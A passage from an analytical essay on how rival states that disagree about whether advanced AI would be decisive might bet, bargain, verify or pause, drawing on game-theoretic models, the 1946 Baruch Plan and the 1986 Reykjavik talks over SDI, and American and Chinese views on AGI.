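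But an offer to bet can convey information. Geanakoplos and Sebenius (1982), in *Don't Bet on It*, show that if two parties share priors, and each knows what sort of information the other might have, discussing whether to accept a bet reveals enough to make it unacceptable. In the example, the sceptic should refuse once it puts the chance of the sign above 25 per cent. If the believer's eagerness raises the sceptic's estimate from 10 to 31 per cent, as in the earlier example of a generous offer, the sceptic expects to lose about 2 and refuses.

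A deal with contingent terms can survive if the parties start from different priors, but private information still makes them cautious. Morris, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Hidden Information*, finds that when both sides have different priors and private information that varies smoothly, a person won't take either side of a bet within some range of odds. Contingent terms are therefore most promising when the disagreement is wide, public and long-standing.

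The parties would also have to choose a sign that both can see, that neither can suppress, and that comes early enough to be useful. They would probably disagree about which sign to use, because the believer will want an early one, even at the risk of a false alarm, and the sceptic will want one so close to the threshold that there may be no time left to act. Whoever develops the most capable systems will usually see the sign first, and may be able to avoid running the test that would reveal it.

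When the sign appears, it changes the sceptic's beliefs as well as its obligations. With a prize gap of 10, a danger of 10 and a private cost of 1, the sceptic would have lost 9 by breaking a mutual slowdown. If the sign raises its prize gap to 80, it would gain 5, so the sceptic first has a reason to break the agreement just as the agreement takes effect.

Hardware might make an agreement harder to back out of. Aarne and Petrie study AI chips with a tamper-resistant processor that could prove what computations a chip had run or block forbidden ones. If changing the chips' rules required signatures from most or all of the participating states, one state couldn't drop the old rules after changing its mind. But tightening the rules after a warning sign would also require signatures, and a state that now wanted to race could refuse to sign. Aarne and Petrie also discuss a ratchet, under which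 the rules start out strict and can only be relaxed. That protects the believer from a late refusal, but the sceptic would have to accept strict limits before seeing any sign, which states might do after a major accident.

### Promises that a winner can ignore

Suppose the two sides agree that whoever comes first will pay the other 40. The loser can retaliate against a winner that doesn't pay if gains turn out to be diffuse, but not if the technology is decisive. A sceptic that sees a 10 per cent chance of a decisive technology should therefore value the promise at 36 if it loses, while a believer that sees a 90 per cent chance should value it at 4. The promise reassures the party that was not much worried about losing, and it is worth least if the technology is decisive, which is the case the believer cares about.

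For the same reason, a sceptic can't reassure a believer by promising to share the winnings if the believer's fears come true. Payments have to fall due while the recipient can still enforce them. The contingent agreement above partly meets this condition, because the believer owes its 10 only if no sign appears, and the sceptic will probably still be able to retaliate then. But the ceiling protects the believer only if it takes effect before anyone crosses the threshold.

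Chips that accept only jointly signed rules could also give the loser a lasting veto. Aarne and Petrie think such rules might guarantee states some say over how others use AI. The guarantee would last only until the winner could defeat the chips' protections or replace the chips, and a believer in decisive AI may expect it to be good at both.

### When power is about to shift

Fearon's second explanation for war applies even when states know everything about each other. A state that is growing stronger may sincerely want peace and still be unable to promise credibly that it won't use its future strength to demand more. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows that a large, rapid shift in power lies behind several kinds of war that had seemed different.

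Suppose two states share benefits worth 100 a year, and a war would permanently destroy a fifth of them. One state, the sceptic, is close to finishing a new technology, and the other, the believer, has to decide whether to attack first. If they fought now, each would have an even chance of winning. The believer thinks the technology would raise the sceptic's chance to 90 per cent, while the sceptic thinks it would raise it only to 55 per cent. If each year's payoff counts 5 per cent less than the last, Powell's formulas give the following values for the believer's options.

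| Believer's option | First year | Each later year | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack now | 40 | 40 | 800 |
| Wait, if the sceptic's chance rises to 90% | Up to 100 | 28 | Up to 632 |
| Wait, if the sceptic's chance rises to 55% | Up to 100 | 56 | Up to 1,164 |

If the believer is right about the technology, it does better by attacking, even if the sceptic would hand over everything for the first year. A promise of about 37 a year afterwards, instead of 28, would prevent the attack. The sceptic would willingly make that promise now, because it would keep 63 a year, whereas a war would leave it with 40. But once the sceptic has the technology, it could get 72 a year by fighting, so the believer has no reason to think it would settle for 63.

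The sceptic estimates that the believer has nothing to gain from a war, because the believer would do better to wait than to attack even if it got nothing in the first year. So the sceptic may offer no concessions, take no precautions, and read the believer's warnings as a bluff. The sceptic's assurances that it has no plan to attack don't help much either, because, as Fearon points out, a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later.

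Whether payoffs are threshold or diffuse matters here too. In another of Fearon's models, which Powell reviews, states bargain over territory that makes its owner stronger. They never fight as long as small concessions bring small changes in power. War becomes possible if some piece of ground, such as a mountain pass, brings a sudden jump in power. When war destroys a fixed share of the benefits, Powell finds that the jump has to be fairly large for war to be possible. If that share is one fifth, the jump has to be at least 25 percentage points. The believer expects the technology to bring a sudden jump in power, while the sceptic expects gradual change.

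Fear of a sudden attack can make an agreement harder to keep. Fearon compares states with a large first-strike advantage to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace but can't trust each other not to shoot first. Repeated dealings don't help them, because the one who is shot can't retaliate. The LessWrong post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that such problems, more than private information, create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence.

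History gives some reason for caution about that conclusion. Fearon quotes A. J. P. Taylor's view that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. But Fearon concludes only that fear of Russia's growing strength made German leaders more willing to risk war in 1914, and doubts that this fear caused the war by itself. Fearon also describes a remedy from classical balance-of-power politics, in which states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains, which reduced the rivals' incentive to attack. A sceptic in the lead could do something similar by sharing the technology, and would expect to lose little by doing so.

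A believer that is unwilling to start a war may still cheat. In Aarne and Petrie's model, a state decides whether to cheat in the same way it decides whether to join, except that the decision depends on its chance of winning if it cheats first.

In the model, both sides have the same values, but the condition also works separately for each. If the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent, a believer that values victory at 2 will cheat whenever doing so gives it a better than 56 per cent chance of winning. A sceptic that values victory at 1.1 won't cheat even if it is certain to win. If the sceptic assumes the believer values victory as little as it does, it will see no need for inspectors.

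### Threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of preventive attack can be a source of stability. They describe a condition called *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If one state seemed about to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals could sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and escalating, if necessary, to strikes on data centres. Because each state expects this, none should make the attempt. They recommend that states make clear what would provoke each level of attack and build large data centres away from cities.

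One advantage of the proposal is that nobody has to keep a promise. But rivals do have to recognize a bid for dominance in time, and the decisive step might be a new algorithm that outsiders cannot see. Sabotage may only delay a project that has copies of its work elsewhere, and a strike on a data centre could start the war it was meant to avoid. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that advances in technology could make this kind of deterrence temporary.

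An article for the Lowy Institute rejects deterrence for AGI more broadly, arguing that both sides would end up in the suicide region described earlier. This objection is strong against threats to retaliate after one side has won, but weaker against sabotage, which is meant to happen before then. However, a state that expects sabotage may rush through the last and most visible stage of its project.

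Disagreement about whether the technology is decisive also makes threats less reliable. A sceptic has little reason to risk a war to stop something it doesn't think is decisive, so its threat may not deter the believer. The believer's threat is more credible, but the sceptic may not know what would provoke an attack. It could build a huge data centre to serve its hospitals and banks, and be attacked because the believer mistook the data centre for a bid to dominate the world.

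### The price of inspection

Arms races, like wars, are puzzling because rivals could negotiate the same outcome and save the expense. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2020) finds that the main obstacle is monitoring. Inspection has to reveal enough of a state's arming to assure its rival that it is complying, but not so much that the rival gains a military advantage. The Belfer Center's announcement of a talk by Vaynman, *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, explains that information used for monitoring can also reveal other capabilities or targets. An inspector who counts the chips in a data centre also learns how to target it with a missile, which is a problem if both sides are relying on threats of sabotage.

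The believer and the sceptic will judge this trade-off differently. In the earlier race that both would join, the believer gained 11 from a mutual slowdown, and a sceptic that put the danger at 1 gained 2. Suppose inspections would reduce each side's gain by 4 because they expose secrets and vulnerable sites. The believer still gains 7, while the sceptic loses 2 and sees the inspections as a foreign intelligence operation that brings it little benefit. The believer could pay the sceptic between 2 and 7 to let the inspectors in. If the believer leads the race, however, it may have more valuable secrets to lose and could be the one that objects.

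Political change can alter how much inspection states will accept. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that arms control can become possible when events such as a change of leader create uncertainty. States that had relied on informal understandings then tend to agree to light monitoring, while those that had expected deception take a calculated risk on intensive verification.

Better hardware could make verification less intrusive. The chips that Aarne and Petrie describe would let an operator prove a particular claim, such as that it had not trained a model above an agreed size, without opening everything else to inspection. Each state would first have to trust the chips, and Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs could build the protective casing for each other's processors. Inspectors would also need to check factories. If they examined one finished device in a thousand, they would have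 a 63 per cent chance of detecting tampering that affected 1,000 devices. They would probably miss a single compromised device, which might be enough to steal a powerful model.

Aarne and Petrie expect chips that only report violations to support a more stable agreement than chips that also block them. If the chips only report, the other side can respond as soon as a violation comes to light, so cheating brings only a small lead. If the chips also block violations, a state that secretly learns to defeat the block could pull ahead while its rival's chips remain locked. Aarne and Petrie make an exception for cases where breaking the rules even briefly could bring a decisive advantage. They didn't find this very plausible in 2025, but a party that strongly believes the technology is decisive might, and would then want chips that block violations. The two sides could therefore disagree about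 which kind of verification is safer as well as how much they need.

### How long a pause can last

In Fudenberg and Koh's models of racing, delays in detecting a rival's actions can undermine restraint. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds that the time available for detection shrinks during a pause, because both sides stop improving their AI but keep accumulating chips. In the main example, the follower starts six months behind. If it broke the pause immediately, it would need 12 months to catch up with the halted leader, because it normally advances mostly by copying and has less to copy as the gap closes. After a year of pause, the added chips would reduce this to 8.6 months, and after two years, to 5.7.

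As this time shrinks, the parties need more intensive monitoring to deter a breakout, and each will spend only as much on it as it gains from the pause. In Gan's example, the agreement is workable until about month 19. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 32, and doubling it prevents the pause from starting. Gan counts only the resources spent on monitoring. If a sceptic thought that exposure harmed it by an equal amount, its total burden would double, which by Gan's formula would be enough to rule out the agreement. Committing both sides to the same safety research extends the original limit to about month 25, because a safer pause is worth more to them.

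These dates depend on chosen payoffs and are not forecasts, but they show how much the size of a decisive lead matters. For two equally capable rivals, Gan finds the following limits.

| Lead that would be decisive | Last month in which the pause is workable |
|---|---|
| 6 months | Never |
| 9 months | 5.7 |
| 12 months | 12.4 |
| 18 months | 22.8 |

Gan doesn't consider the case where the rivals disagree about how long a lead must be to be decisive. If the believer thinks six months would be enough and the sceptic thinks it would take eighteen, the believer will ask for three times as much monitoring at the start as the sceptic considers necessary. By the believer's estimate, the burden of that monitoring is greater than the value of the pause to either side.

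The believer may also want more than deterrence. At the beginning of Gan's main example, a 32 per cent chance of detection in time is enough to make cheating unprofitable, but a follower that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Reducing that to 10 per cent would take about six times as much monitoring, which would cost each party 5.2, while the pause is worth only 1.5. A believer that fears for its survival might therefore refuse an agreement even though its rival would have no reason to break it.

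Detection also deters nobody unless the side that finds a violation is prepared to respond. NIPP (2026), an American think tank, says in a paper critical of arms control that Washington tends to avoid acting on violations to protect the process. That is a partisan reading of the record, but a sceptic could be reluctant to respond for a different reason. In Gan's example, both sides would restart development after catching a cheat. Suppose instead that the sceptic values control half as much, and puts correspondingly more value on benefits it would enjoy whoever was in control. By Gan's formulas, it would then get 1.0 by restarting and 1.4 by continuing to pause alone, so it would not restart. The believer knows this and expects 3.2 from cheating and 2.5 from complying, so no amount of monitoring will deter it.

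Such a sceptic wouldn't race without an agreement either, so it would have to pay the believer to pause. It could pay in instalments and stop after a violation. Stopping would save it money, so this threat is much more credible than a threat to join a race it doesn't want to run. The believer would still cheat if it expected the lead to be worth more than the remaining payments.

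## Two Cold War negotiations over disputed weapons

The United States and the Soviet Union twice negotiated over a weapon whose importance they described very differently. In 1946 Stalin played down the atomic bomb, which only the Americans had, and talks on controlling it failed. In the 1980s Soviet scientists doubted that an American missile defence would work, and the two governments signed a treaty on other weapons without settling that argument.

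### The American monopoly

American officials disagreed about how long their monopoly would last. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed wartime science, put the American and British lead at three or four years at most, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. They expected a worldwide arms race with bigger bombs, and thought only international agreements against secret research and surprise attack could provide security. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need twenty years. If each year of monopoly was worth 10 units, giving it up would mean losing at most 40 units by the first estimate and 200 by the second.

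Bush and Conant's thinking shaped the Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946, which was mainly the work of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The report proposed an international authority that would own and develop atomic energy, including its dangerous parts. According to the encyclopedia entry *Baruch Plan*, the report did not propose outlawing the bomb. Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised several presidents, turned the report into a formal American proposal and presented it to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. In his speech, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he argued that terror alone had never stopped people from using a weapon. He also wanted punishments for violators that no great power could veto.

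### Who would go first

Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after a system of control and punishment was working. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later by proposing the opposite sequence. All states would first ban the bomb and destroy their stocks within three months, and work out the controls afterwards.

Each side wanted the other to take the first irreversible step. Suppose a completed agreement is worth 10 to each side, and a party that goes first loses *L* if the other then stops. That party should go first only if it thinks the chance of completion is above *L*/(*L* + 10). If *L* is 40, the chance must be above 80 per cent. Smaller steps would help by reducing *L*. If *L* is 10, the chance need only be above 50 per cent.

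Some of the steps were hard to divide, though. Once inspectors had found a secret factory, the Soviet Union couldn't make its location secret again, and American bombers might one day use the information. The Americans could destroy their bombs but would still know how to build more. This was a commitment problem, and it would have existed even if the two governments had agreed about what the bomb could do.

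On 24 July Gromyko said the Soviet Union would not accept the plan. Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), which is sympathetic to the Soviet side, emphasizes that the new authority would have decided by majority vote, outside the Security Council's control, and that the United States could count on a majority. At the end of December the UN's atomic energy commission approved a version of the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not take effect without Soviet consent, and the talks continued without result until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

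### What Stalin believed

In September 1946, while the commission was still meeting, Stalin answered written questions from Alexander Werth of the *Sunday Times*. *The Chargé in the Soviet Union (Durbrow) to the Secretary of State* reproduces the translation that the American embassy cabled to Washington. Stalin said that atom bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves and could not decide a war. But he added that the American monopoly created a threat, for which he named two remedies: the monopoly would not last, and the use of the bomb would be prohibited. When another journalist raised the subject in October, Stalin referred him to this answer and denied that the Soviet Union had a bomb, according to an interview published by the Wilson Center.

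Stalin was already pursuing the first remedy. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, the Soviet leadership put the secret police chief Lavrentiy Beria in charge of a crash programme to build an atomic bomb. The programme had priority for scientists, prison labour and materials in a country devastated by the war. According to a later, second-hand account, Stalin told the programme's leaders that Hiroshima had upset the balance of power and that a Soviet bomb would remove a great danger.

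Stalin's public scepticism about the bomb may have been a bargaining position. He had the usual motive for hiding any fear of it, because Washington wanted inspection and a limited veto in return for giving it up. He also told Werth that officials in the West were spreading talk of war to frighten naive partners into concessions, so he was thinking about how fear affects negotiations.

There is also evidence that some of the scepticism was sincere. In November 1945 Stalin privately told the Polish communist leader Władysław Gomułka that armies, not atomic bombs, decide wars, although he had reason to reassure an ally. The claim was also reasonable while the United States had so few bombs. The prediction about the monopoly was based partly on detailed information that Soviet spies had obtained about the American design.

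Stalin therefore probably doubted that the bomb could win a war against the Soviet Union but took seriously what the United States might do with a monopoly on it, such as threatening weaker neighbours or pressing for concessions. These beliefs are compatible because a weapon that isn't decisive can still be worth an enormous effort to match.

Stalin's tone changed once the Soviet Union had its own bombs. In the CVCE's *Interview with Stalin (6 October 1951)* (1951), he confirmed a recent test and said supporters of the bomb would agree to ban it only when they saw they had lost their monopoly. This suggests he had not expected an acceptable ban in 1946, whatever he said about the bomb's military value.

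The episode supports the earlier conclusion that a government's statements during talks are weak evidence of its beliefs. It gives much less support to the idea that a sceptical government will hold back because it sees little to win. Anyone who took Stalin at his word would have wrongly predicted a modest Soviet programme. The case also fits poorly with the simple models of restraint, in which both parties carry out their side of a deal at the same time. The 1946 dispute over timing was enough by itself to prevent a deal, so the failure is poor evidence that disagreement about whether the weapon was decisive was the obstacle.

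### A shield against missiles

On 23 March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced a research programme to defend the United States against ballistic missiles, partly with weapons in space. The programme became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars". The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 had tightly limited such defences, because a state that could block retaliation might be tempted to strike first.

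Soviet leaders publicly accused Reagan of seeking that advantage. Even a defence that could not stop a full Soviet attack would be dangerous if it could stop the few missiles that survived an American first strike. Reagan denied any such aim and saw SDI as a way to make nuclear weapons unnecessary.

The public Soviet position puzzled observers. *'Star Wars' Plan Stirs Soviet Fears of U.S. Arms Superiority*, which the Los Angeles Times published just after the Reykjavik summit of October 1986, pointed out that Moscow had ridiculed the system as ineffective and easy to outflank, yet was determined to stop it. If Moscow believed its own criticism, it must have had some other reason for wanting to stop the system.

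The private record is clearer here than it is for Stalin. Pavel Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War* (2017) draws on the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior official who dealt with the Soviet defence industry. A commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov concluded that even prototypes of beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. The defence industry nevertheless saw a chance to get funding for its own projects. In July 1985 the government approved two large programmes of missile defence and space weapons, D-20 and SK-1000, though many of their projects predated SDI.

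Soviet experts also worked on cheaper ways to defeat a shield. A missile could burn its engines for a shorter time, giving the defence less time to hit it, or rotate so that a laser could not keep heating one spot. In one design, a large missile would carry eight second stages, so the defence would soon face eight targets instead of one. Other experts proposed attacking the American satellites.

Podvig reports a Soviet estimate that one such programme, consisting mainly of anti-satellite weapons, would cost about 5 per cent as much as D-20 and less than 1 per cent as much as SK-1000. Soviet cost figures are unreliable, as Podvig warns, but even a large error would leave the countermeasures far cheaper than copying SDI.

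According to papers prepared before the summit and published by David Holloway in *The Soviet Preparation for Reykjavik*, the Soviet Union was four or five years behind in research on space-based defences. The first American deployments were expected by 2000 at the earliest, and full-scale deployment only after 2010. Mikhail Gorbachev had a more immediate worry. He told the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, a few days before the summit that a new stage of the arms race would be beyond the country's strength.

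### Reykjavik

Reagan and Gorbachev met in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986. They came close to agreeing to halve their long-range nuclear forces. They also agreed to remove their medium-range missiles from Europe, with each side keeping 100 warheads elsewhere. Gorbachev insisted that these cuts were a package, conditional on both sides staying in the ABM Treaty for ten years and confining work on space defences to the laboratory.

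Reagan responded by offering to share the system. The US State Department's *Editorial Note* describes an American plan from that June under which either side would share a defence once tests witnessed by both had shown that it worked. At Reykjavik Reagan offered a treaty to that effect, tied to the elimination of ballistic missiles. If Gorbachev had trusted the offer, it would have turned a threshold payoff into a diffuse one.

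But Gorbachev did not take the promise seriously. According to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he said the United States would not sell the Soviet Union oil-drilling equipment or even milk factories. Reagan replied that he would give up the project if he thought others would not get the benefits. Gorbachev said he doubted that Reagan knew what the project contained. Reagan was probably sincere, but he would have left office years before the promise had to be kept.

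In the same conversation, Gorbachev said that SDI was not a military concern for the Soviet Union, which would respond in a different way. He said his difficulty was explaining to his people and allies why they should cut their missiles while the ABM Treaty was being destroyed. His dismissal of SDI could have been a bluff to make the program look worthless, but it fits what his experts had told him.

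The talks broke down over the word "laboratory", which Reagan would not accept. He had accepted ten years in the treaty, and the two leaders had discussed eliminating all nuclear weapons in that time. In the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting*, Reagan explains that critics at home would accuse him of breaking his promise to the American people. Gorbachev replies that in Moscow they would call him a fool if he let the United States test in space while both sides disarmed.

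The leaders were arguing about a decade of tests for a system that Soviet experts estimated would not be complete for at least 24 years, so it is hard to attribute the Soviet demand to fear of an imminent decisive weapon. Podvig argues that Soviet leaders wanted deep cuts in offensive forces and saw SDI as an obstacle. They were also struggling to control their own defence industry, which could use an American programme to justify a Soviet one. An arms race in space could therefore hurt the Soviet Union even if SDI never worked.

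In the US State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, however, Reagan described the package as an attempt to kill SDI. Like the generous offers discussed earlier, the intensity of the Soviet demand could have made SDI seem more valuable than Soviet experts thought it was.

### Untying the package

On 28 February 1987 Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would negotiate on medium-range missiles separately from SDI. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed that December, eliminated both sides' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and put no limit on SDI. The Soviet Union had to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States. It even gave up the new Oka missile, although it had tested the Oka only to 400 kilometres.

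A change of belief is an attractive explanation. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, find that by early 1987 Gorbachev and his circle no longer feared SDI as a possible first-strike weapon. They partly credit Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev, scientists who did not think the system was feasible. Andrei Sakharov, the physicist and dissident whom Gorbachev had just released from internal exile, also argued for untying the package.

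The belief that SDI was weak does not by itself explain why Gorbachev offered a separate treaty in February 1987 and not at Reykjavik in October 1986. Velikhov's commission had reported well before Reykjavik, and Gorbachev had told colleagues in March 1986 to stop being afraid of SDI. The formal countermeasure programmes cannot explain the February decision either. The Politburo ordered proposals for them two days after Reykjavik, but the defence leadership did not receive the results until July 1987, and the government approved them after that. The programmes may better explain why the Soviet side let the SDI issue drop at the Washington summit in December, as Podvig suggests.

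The decision to separate the issues does not by itself show that anyone's belief about the technology changed, as the simple calculation below illustrates with invented values.

| Terms | Value to United States | Value to Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Missile treaty alone | 6 | 4 |
| Laboratory limit on SDI | −20 | 8 |
| Package of both | −14 | 12 |

The United States rejects the package but would sign the missile treaty. The Soviet Union likes the package best, but should hold out for it only if it thinks the chance of eventually getting the package is above one third, since a one-third chance of 12 is worth the same as a certain 4. If it comes to value the laboratory limit at 2 instead of 8, the package is worth 6 and the chance has to be above two thirds.

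So a Soviet government that started with an estimate of 50 per cent could change course because it decided that SDI mattered less, or because it decided that Reagan was unlikely to give in, even if its opinion of SDI stayed the same.

### Rival explanations

The argument that apparently persuaded Gorbachev was of the second kind. On 25 February 1987 his adviser Alexander Yakovlev wrote that Gorbachev needed a separate medium-range treaty soon if he hoped to sign a larger one with Reagan, given the strength of the Republican right and the coming presidential election. The Politburo approved the change the next day. In notes of a Politburo discussion published by the National Security Archive, Gorbachev complains that Washington is gaining time to develop SDI, and says that untying the package would make the biggest impression on world opinion. He evidently still cared about SDI, but he was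 thinking about politics at least as much as about technology.

Savranskaya and Blanton give even more weight to trust. They think that after two summits Soviet leaders felt less threatened by the United States and so saw the same research programme as less dangerous. This effect is hard to separate from a change of belief about the technology, because a leader who no longer expects an attack has less reason to worry about a shield, however well it works.

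The treaty was also worth having for its own sake, because it removed the American Pershing II missiles in Europe, which Gorbachev had described as a gun pressed to the Soviet temple. He had to overrule his generals to get it. He and his foreign minister kept the chief of the General Staff out of the meeting where they conceded the Oka missile. In May 1987 a West German landed a light aircraft beside Red Square, and Gorbachev used the embarrassment to replace a defence minister who had called the concession a crime. The contract zone therefore depended on which Soviet officials had a say.

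Others believe that SDI itself forced the Soviet Union to make concessions by threatening it with an arms race it could not afford. Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, has long thought that the programme played some part in ending the Cold War, according to the introduction to his *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*. Gorbachev's private remark about a race beyond the country's strength supports this view. But according to a National Security Archive document, he said in a Politburo meeting after Reykjavik that the Americans were wrong to think an arms race could exhaust the Soviet Union.

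Podvig finds no sign that SDI added much to Soviet military spending, because most of the projects in the Soviet response already existed and few went beyond plans on paper. The Soviet Union also did not have to match the American programme, since it could use cheap countermeasures. Fear of the cost probably made Gorbachev more eager to end the arms race in general. But the claim that SDI produced the treaty fits the sequence of events less well, because the treaty came only after he stopped demanding limits on SDI.

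A change of belief about the technology was therefore probably helpful but not sufficient. It made the concession less frightening, while Yakovlev's timetable and the growing trust between the leaders gave Gorbachev reasons to make it in February 1987. Reagan had not changed his mind about SDI. The parties could sign because the sceptical side stopped asking the other to give up the disputed technology, which is easier for a side that doubts the technology than for one that believes in it.

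### How far two cases can be taken

These two cases show that a government can belittle a weapon in public while working hard to build it, and that rivals can sign a major treaty while they still disagree about a new technology. Two cases are too few to show how often either happens, especially since both come from the same rivalry and are well known because so much was at stake.

The two negotiations also differ in ways that prevent a controlled comparison. Stalin and Gorbachev led very different governments, and the bomb already existed in 1946, whereas the full SDI system was never built. The evidence is also uneven. Gorbachev's aides kept notes that historians can now read, but much of what Stalin said privately about the bomb survives only in other people's recollections. Savranskaya and Blanton note that the Soviet General Staff's archives are still closed.

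The INF Treaty is also a weaker precedent for limiting a disputed technology than its success suggests, because it covered missiles that both sides had already built and could count, and did not limit SDI. Of the two negotiations, only the 1946 one produced a formal American proposal to put the disputed technology itself under international control, and the Soviet Union rejected it.

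## American and Chinese beliefs about advanced AI

The heads of America's leading AI companies tend to talk as if advanced AI will be decisive, while China's economic plans suggest scepticism. But views vary within each country. President Trump's officials disagree about AGI, several Chinese companies aim to build it, and the Chinese state funds research towards it.

### Believers and doubters in America

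The idea that AGI would be decisive influenced American policy under President Biden. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes three beliefs that spread among officials after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022: AGI would come soon, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. The government had already sharply restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, partly because some of the people involved held such views.

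In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that democracies develop AI quickly while denying their rivals chips. Authoritarian countries could then choose between liberalizing in return for AI's economic benefits and facing a superior military. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejected a halt to development, partly because he believed authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

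Many of the people who warn about a race also profit from it. According to Transformer, OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public money. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argued in *Situational Awareness* that AI would be decisive, now runs an investment fund of more than $1.5 billion. The fund is weak evidence that he believes his forecast, because it mainly buys shares in energy, chip and data-centre companies, which could rise as long as companies keep building, even if AGI turns out not to be decisive.

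Trump's officials still describe AI as a race but disagree about what winning means. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. David Sacks, then in charge of White House AI policy, said that winning means the world runs on American technology rather than Chinese technology. The administration's 2025 AI Action Plan likewise calls for "global dominance" through wide adoption of American products. A country could win that contest by degrees, as in a proportional split, without anyone crossing a threshold.

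According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins" when he rejected a slowdown in September 2026. The remark sounds as if he believes AI will be decisive, but it could equally refer to markets.

Some people outside the government have doubts too. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired a national commission that warned in 2021 that America was unprepared for China's progress in AI. He has since criticized America's narrow focus on AGI and praised China for applying AI throughout society. Alvin Graylin, who has spent 35 years in technology businesses in both countries, goes further and rejects the idea of a decisive advantage. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, he argues that AI has no finish line and that rivals quickly copy any advance.

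Graylin compares the rivalry to a stag hunt in which America chases superintelligence alone while China collects hares, the smaller but dependable gains from everyday AI. The comparison is misleading because a lone hunter can't catch the stag, whereas one country might well build superintelligence by itself. If America gains nothing from the attempt, it will be because superintelligence gave it no lasting advantage, which is the point in dispute.

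### Adoption in China's plans

China's main national plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. It aims to spread AI through the economy, and its most urgent concerns are growth and demographic problems. The five-year plan that Beijing released in March 2026 commits the country only to "explore development paths" for general AI. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, the same examples that sceptics usually give.

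Even the phrase "general AI" is ambiguous, because the standard Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", which might just be a program that does several kinds of task. China's Politburo called for developing general AI in 2023. A few months later, an article in the party newspaper *People's Daily* explained the term in the more modest sense. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, examined the term in early 2025 in a staged debate about whether China was racing to AGI.

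China's industry ministry named general AI as a funding priority but listed it beside humanoid robots and the metaverse. The data centres it described would have only 1,024 specialized chips each, while American companies were by then building clusters of 100,000. ChinaTalk concluded that the case that China was not racing to build general AI was stronger than the case that it was, especially for the government.

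In an article for The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke report that most of China's influential policy advisers don't expect AGI soon and see today's methods as a promising but probably inadequate step towards it. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also think it is unclear whether China's top leaders want AGI at all.

Chinese companies have put much of their effort into cheaper models, free model downloads and physical products. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes smartphones that can order food by operating other apps, expanding robotaxi services and factories preparing to make humanoid robots by the thousand. Brookings attributes this focus partly to government policy and partly to necessity, because export controls and a shortage of money make it nearly impossible for Chinese companies to match American computing power.

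These accounts are not fully independent. Transformer's article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, and it quotes the Brookings commentary. It also relies on Matt Sheehan, whom the Los Angeles Times consulted about the Geneva talks. The accounts may all be right, but a few specialists reading the same public documents could make the same mistake.

### Chinese ambitions for AGI

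CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, presents the main challenge to this view. It agrees that China is ahead of the United States in applying AI across society but denies that the state has given up on AGI. It says China supports several routes to AGI at once: large language models like those in the West, AI modelled on the brain, systems that connect brains to computers, and AI that learns by acting in the physical world.

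Many leading Chinese scientists think the last of these routes is the most promising. If they are right, a robot in a factory can be both a useful product and a step towards AGI. Work that looks like ordinary adoption to an American observer might then be part of a long-term AGI programme.

Several founders of Chinese AI companies say openly that they are pursuing AGI or superintelligence. ChinaTalk quotes Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek as saying "Our destination is AGI" and Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI as calling AGI the only meaningful pursuit of the next ten years. Tang Jie, who founded Zhipu, said the company was researching superintelligence and wanted to lead the world. Others disagreed, including Robin Li, the head of Baidu, who said that the most powerful AI of the time was far from AGI and that nobody yet knew how to get there.

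Someone can want to build AGI without being a believer in the sense used here. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, calls AGI his company's ultimate goal and gives a commercial reason. He says about half the world's output is paid out as wages, so AI that could do most human work would create the largest industry on earth. Wu could expect this without thinking that the first company or country to reach AGI would dominate the rest, because an industry can have many profitable firms.

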